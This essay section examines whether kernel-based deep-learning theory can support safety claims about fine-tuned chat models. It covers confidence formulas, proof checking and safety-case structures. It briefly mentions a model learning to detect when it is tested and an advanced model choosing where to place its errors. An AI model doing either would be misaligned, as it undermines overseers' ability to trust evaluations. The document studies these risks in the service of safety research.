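If the kernel theory fails when features change too much, one response is to build models whose features change little. Roberts and Yaida defended something close to this in a 2022 online exchange about their book. They argued that the kernel theory's parametrisation is close to common practice, and that under μP features change so much that their formulas for the trained network no longer apply. They suggested, half in jest, that using μP would be self-defeating for someone interested in safety.

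A critic who worked on AI safety replied that the theory predicts best near the kernel limit, where the network does the least of the representation learning that worries safety researchers. A developer could therefore make the system more predictable only to the extent that they impaired its ability to learn. The critic added that a larger network should normally work better, so a parametrisation in which extra width stops the features from changing is probably a bad choice.

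Roberts and Yaida answered that networks from simple ones up to GPT-3 work well with a depth-to-width ratio between 0.01 and 0.1. Their first correction should therefore describe such networks fairly accurately. They also pointed out that, under either parametrisation, a larger ratio makes results vary more from one random start to another.

Roberts and Yaida's argument from the small ratio is the weaker part of their case. A small ratio does not show that a network trains lazily unless its scaling also follows the kernel rules, and the hidden states of Zhang and colleagues' language models changed a great deal despite a small ratio. Theorists have also made progress on the regime that Roberts and Yaida considered too hard to analyse. The evolving-kernel equations describe feature learning at full strength for small networks and small data sets. Both these equations and the first correction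 require far too much computation for a language model.

The critic is right about pretraining. In the kernel limit, pretraining leaves almost no reusable features, so a chat model built that way would lose most of the benefit. Lazy networks can also need much more data. At the rates Geiger and colleagues reported for handwritten digits, a lazy network would need about a million examples to match a feature-learning network trained on 10,000, ignoring constants.

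Making a network more predictable does not always reduce its ability to learn proportionally. Geiger and colleagues' fully connected networks usually performed better in the lazy regime. In fine-tuning, a pretrained model already has useful features, so it may not need to change much. On Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' grammar task, a moderate penalty on movement away from the pretrained weights kept the model closer to its linearised version with almost no loss of accuracy, though the penalty helped much less on film reviews.

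The workable version of the proposal is therefore to pretrain a model normally and keep later training runs close to linear. For the customer-service run, the developer could choose a penalty, a short run and a small learning rate, then check the kernel's scores between transcripts and weapons questions at several points during training. This calculation could bound how much the run changes the model's answers, but it could not show whether the model would have helped with weapons before the run, because that ability would come from pretraining, when the features were free to change.

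## Deciding how much weight a theory-based safety claim can carry

Trusting the developer's bound on the customer-service run means judging that the derivation is correct and that the run stays inside the domain where the derivation holds. These judgements need different evidence, and a reader can put a rough probability on each.

### Putting numbers on the two judgements

Physicists have calculated that a particle collider has almost no chance of destroying the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound, so anyone using it also has to account for the chance that the argument is flawed.

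Their formula carries over to safety claims. Let d be the probability that the derivation is right, m the probability that its domain includes the model, and b the probability that the claim is true anyway if the argument fails on either count. For a theorem that guarantees safety within its domain:

confidence = d m + (1 − d m) b

Suppose the theorem is certain, there is a 20% chance that the network trains in the regime the theorem assumes, and the safety claim has a 50% chance of being true if it doesn't. Confidence in the claim is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. If measurement raises the chance that the regime matches to 90%, confidence rises to 95%.

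| Derivation is right | Regime matches | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 58% |
| 100% | 20% | 60% |
| 80% | 90% | 86% |
| 100% | 90% | 95% |

With a doubtful regime, removing all doubt about the proof adds two points. Measuring the regime adds 28, even if nobody checks the proof.

The value of b deserves some thought, because a run that changes the model's features is also the run most likely to have changed its answers about weapons. If b is 30%, confidence at a 20% match is only 44%. For rare harms it is easier to work with the remaining risk, (1 − d m)(1 − b). If a reader thinks the risk is 1 in 100 when the argument fails, a theorem that is certain to be correct, with a 90% match, reduces the risk to 1 in 1,000. The risk stays at that level even if the theorem implies that the harm is impossible. Ord and colleagues give the example of a report in which the estimated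 chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is, the overall risk is about one in a million.

Raising m, the probability that the run is lazy, from 20% to 90% means raising the odds from 1:4 to 9:1, a factor of 36. If lazy runs pass a test 90% of the time, other runs must pass it no more than 2.5% of the time for a pass to raise the odds that much. If half of the other runs passed, a pass would raise m only to 31%, and confidence to 66%. A small kernel distance probably isn't enough evidence, since the distance can be small even when the score between a transcript and a weapons question has changed a lot.

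The probability of a match also depends on the question. Ord and colleagues ask whether a model is adequate, meaning that it predicts the relevant features precisely enough, rather than whether it is correct. A climate model that gets global temperature right may be inadequate for predicting local rainfall. Likewise, a kernel that predicts the chat model's accuracy on transcripts may be inadequate for predicting how the chat model responds to one weapons question.

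A kernel argument usually depends on several conditions, such as a short training run, small steps and the right optimiser. If there are four and each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all hold is 66% if they are independent, and anywhere from 60% to 90% if they are not. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), propose a method that treats subclaims differently depending on how independent they are. They had argued in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement. So these probabilities are most useful for finding the weakest part of an argument.

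### What a computer-checked proof adds

Mistakes in calculations are common. Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies that found dosing errors in about 1–2% of drug administrations, and a sample of papers from two leading journals in which about 11% of the statistical results were flawed. A proof checker such as Lean removes almost all of this doubt, and AI systems can now prove research-level theorems and help formalise them, so a high d is getting easier to reach.

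None of this changes the network's width, m. The older result in Zhu's files passes Lean's check even though its assumption cannot hold with a fixed constant as networks widen. When proofs are easy to generate, a developer can also produce a hundred valid theorems and publish only the one whose assumptions suit the claim, so a reader should ask what else the developer tried to prove.

AI can help with measurement too, by writing and running the experiments. But someone still has to decide which inputs to measure and how much change to tolerate. Simon and colleagues make a related argument, in reply to people who would leave theory to AI, that human oversight needs a theory people can read.

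### Signs that someone is overusing a limit

One reason to give a theory-based safety claim less weight is that the theory matches real networks only on easy tasks. Linearised image networks, for instance, could perform nearly as well as real ones on handwritten digits but did much worse on photographs, which are harder. If a developer cites only results on easy tasks, the reader should ask for results on the hardest task anyone tried.

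A safety claim also carries less weight if it lacks a measured error. "The run is approximately lazy" is worth less than "the score changes by less than 0.01, and the kernel's predictions were off by 0.002 on similar questions," because the first is harder to refute. A proven bound can have the same defect. The poisoning certificates, for example, depend on constants that were not calculated.

The most serious warning sign is an idealisation that removes the failure people are worried about. Simon and colleagues use the ideal gas law as an example of a limit that works well for finite systems. The law ignores the attraction between molecules, so an ideal gas never condenses, however cold it gets. An engineer can use the law to estimate the pressure in a pipe, but not as evidence that the gas won't condense there.

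Suppose the worry is that training will give a model a new internal representation, for instance of whether it is being tested. The kernel limit rules this out for any training data, so the fact that it does so here is no evidence about this model. It would also have wrongly ruled out a known case, in which researchers trained a network on move sequences from the board game Othello and found that it had built a representation of the board. Neurons that detect board positions would be vanishingly rare in a random network, and kernel theory assumes that training leaves the mix of neurons as it was.

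### What theorists and their critics expect from theory

Simon and colleagues hope for a theory that avoids these mistakes. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics that describe motion, and they want it to be "humble", with its results taught alongside the limits of where they apply. They also say that a general benefit of finite size that nobody can get any other way would refute their Discretization Hypothesis.

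Their programme favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous bounds on the worst case, which limits its use for safety. A model that refuses 999 of 1,000 weapons requests does well on average, but the one it answers could still cause serious harm. They argue more modestly that theory would help regulators, who will struggle to govern a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and interpretability researchers, who need firmer definitions of what they are looking for.

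*Quick Paper Review*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the paper it reviewed made a better case that some theory will exist than that the theory will be useful. The reviewer argued that most of the research explains known phenomena after the fact, and that although μP is an exception, researchers could also have found its rules by experiment or from toy models. The reviewer saw no hope that such a theory would reveal the algorithm a particular network has learned, let alone serve as a tool for auditing it.

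A few days later the same reviewer partly recanted in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Having read more, the reviewer credited mean-field theory and Tensor Programs with cumulative progress and falsifiable predictions that held up in practice. But the reviewer still called the NTK "definitely not how neural networks learn", remained doubtful about predicting which features a network will learn, and agreed with a commenter that μP by itself has little to do with safety. A commenter on a companion post, *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, argued that the corrected kernel theory keeps most of the NTK's poor generalisation. So neither side of this debate supports basing a claim about pretraining on a fixed kernel.

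#### Data and baselines

Other critics object that width limits have little to do with the content of the data, and so can't explain abilities that come only from meaningful text. Defenders reply that mean-field theory takes the data as an input, and critics answer that it uses only coarse properties of the data. As an example, a commenter on the first review wrote that writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody knows how to derive that in a principled way from the loss functions of the three tasks.

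The developer's question about transcripts and weapons is of this kind, so the developer has to measure the pretrained model's kernel rather than derive it.

Some alignment researchers defend the NTK for a narrower use, as a baseline without feature learning. Researchers can check whether the examples where the kernel fails and a real network succeeds are the ones that depend on learned features. This use seems sound to the extent that the comparison is fair, since the kernel's failures can be informative even if the kernel is inaccurate.

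#### The steam engine

Jesse Hoogland, who had dismissed the NTK in *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'* (2023), argues in the 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* that guardrails on today's models and evaluations of dangerous capabilities will not be enough without a deeper theory. Hoogland's example is a steam packet's boiler that exploded at Norwich in 1817 and killed ten people. A committee of the House of Commons recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. It also saw a need for long-term research, and thermodynamics followed some decades later. Hoogland compares the safety valves to guardrails and the pressure tests to evaluations.

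Engineers had safety valves long before they had a theory of heat, and a valve opens at its set pressure whether or not anyone understands heat. This history supports practical measures at least as much as it supports theory.

Singular learning theory, which Hoogland prefers, also differs from practice, since it describes an idealised Bayesian learner and real networks are trained by gradient descent. Hoogland acknowledges this gap and proposes testing the theory's predictions on real networks.

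#### Can only experiments validate an expansion?

Singular learning theory compares regions of weight space by a quantity called the free energy, whose leading terms for n examples are

n × loss + λ log n

Here λ, the learning coefficient, is smaller for simpler solutions, and the learner favours the region with the lowest total. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and λ = 5, and a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 20. With 100 examples the totals are 34 and 102, so the learner favours the simple solution. With a million examples it favours the complex one, whose total is lower by almost 9,800.

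The formula drops smaller terms. If they added up to 100 in favour of the complex solution, they would reverse the result at 100 examples and make no difference at a million. A commenter on the reviewer's second post therefore doubted that the theory suits networks with far more parameters than data. A defender replied that scientists routinely use such approximations successfully, and that one cannot tell from theory alone when they are valid, so one has to run experiments. The first commenter disagreed, saying that one can estimate the size of the dropped terms or work out special cases, and that an experiment may not measure what the experimenter thinks it does.

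Both seem partly right. In the two-weight model, the corrections showed when the expansion had failed. But a small next term is weaker evidence that the expansion has succeeded, because it counts as evidence only if the expansion is around the right limit. Measurements of language models' hidden states, not more calculation around the kernel limit, showed that a tiny depth-to-width ratio does not stop features from changing during training.

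### What earns trust

Predictions made in advance are stronger evidence than explanations of known results. Before the run, the developer could record the kernel's predicted change in the answer to each of 200 weapons questions, then compare these predictions with the results. Most answers will hardly change, so a forecast of "no change" would look accurate too. The kernel's predictions should count as evidence only if they are more accurate than that forecast, especially on the questions whose answers change most.

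The error should also shrink as the theory predicts. If it falls as 1/√n, where n is now the width, then quadrupling the width should halve it. Errors of 8%, 4% and 2% at widths of 500, 2,000 and 8,000 fit this. Errors of 8%, 7% and 6.5% suggest that something other than width is responsible.

A developer can't widen a finished chat model but can vary how far its weights move. By a simple Taylor estimate, the gap between a model and its linearised version is proportional to the square of that distance. On Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' grammar task, a moderate penalty cut the distance by almost two thirds, which by this estimate should have removed close to 90% of the gap. The measured divergence fell by only a third. The estimate is crude, and the two models also follow different training paths, but a result like this is a reason to investigate what else separates them.

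Finally, the developer should monitor whether training stays in the regime the theory assumes, and should decide before the run what measurement will stop it, because a limit chosen after seeing the measurements is much less convincing. For instance, training could stop if the score between any transcript and a weapons question exceeds 5% of the inputs' scores with themselves.

### Theory inside a safety case

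Developers increasingly present such arguments as safety cases, a method used in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says a safety case consists of a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. In 2024 it warned that early sketches of safety cases for advanced AI would not give high confidence, and that most crucial details would depend on scientific debate about experiments.

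In its 2025 research agenda, UK AISI's alignment team proposes "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a training process will meet a specification if it gets enough resources, such as training time and network capacity. The team pairs these proofs with evidence that real training reaches the guaranteed result. It takes this approach because it thinks tests on current models may be too weak and full formal verification too hard.

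Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply this to a model trained by debate, in which two AI systems argue and a judge rewards the winner. Theirs was the first detailed sketch with theory about training as its central evidence. One part of the case is that honest play wins the game, which a proof could support. Another is that training has reached that winning play. For this second part, they cite a proof about a simpler kind of game, call it weak evidence because debate is a different kind, and list what could defeat it. Where they have only a hunch, they leave the evidence blank. They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this type.

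Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, explains why the second part is hard. Proofs that training converges efficiently exist for convex losses, but the losses of today's models usually aren't convex. Under the kernel theory the loss would be convex, but only if training leaves the features fixed, and teaching a model to debate honestly may well require them to change.

Even a valid guarantee can mislead if it allows a small error rate. Learning theory usually treats errors as random, but the UK AISI team warns that an advanced model might choose where to make them. An error rate of 0.1% over a million answers is 1,000 errors, which may do little harm if they are random but could do much more if the model makes them where they matter most.

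Buhl and colleagues would state a real safety case in probabilities. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that developers often cannot support a plain yes-or-no claim. Buhl and colleagues also suggest combining independent arguments. If a kernel argument has a 90% chance of applying and an independent one has a 50% chance, the chance that both fail is only 5%. Combining two theorems that assume the same fixed kernel doesn't reduce the risk in this way, because both fail if the kernel isn't fixed.

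The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases concentrate too much on the moment of deployment. They write that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and that tests are only one part of the argument. They want developers to start from the hazards and keep the case up to date until they retire the system. Otherwise the case can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made. They also object to splitting a model's life into separate cases, as a bound on a single fine-tuning run does.

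Starting from the hazard, that the chat model helps someone build a weapon, gives the developer's bound a smaller place:

| What has to be true | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused before the run | Tests and attempts to break its safeguards | A successful attack nobody tried |
| The bound follows from its assumptions | Computer-checked proof | An assumption that no real model meets |
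| The kernel fits the optimiser | Sign-based kernel for early Adam steps | Large steps, or a long run |
| The scores stay small | Measurements at several points in the run | Growth between measurements |
| The sampled questions cover the hazard | Many phrasings, languages and types of weapon | A kind of request missing from the sample |

Theory helps mainly with the second row, and the other four rows need experiments. The developer also has to repeat the experiments in the last three rows for every later fine-tuning run, because each run starts from different weights and so has a different initial kernel.
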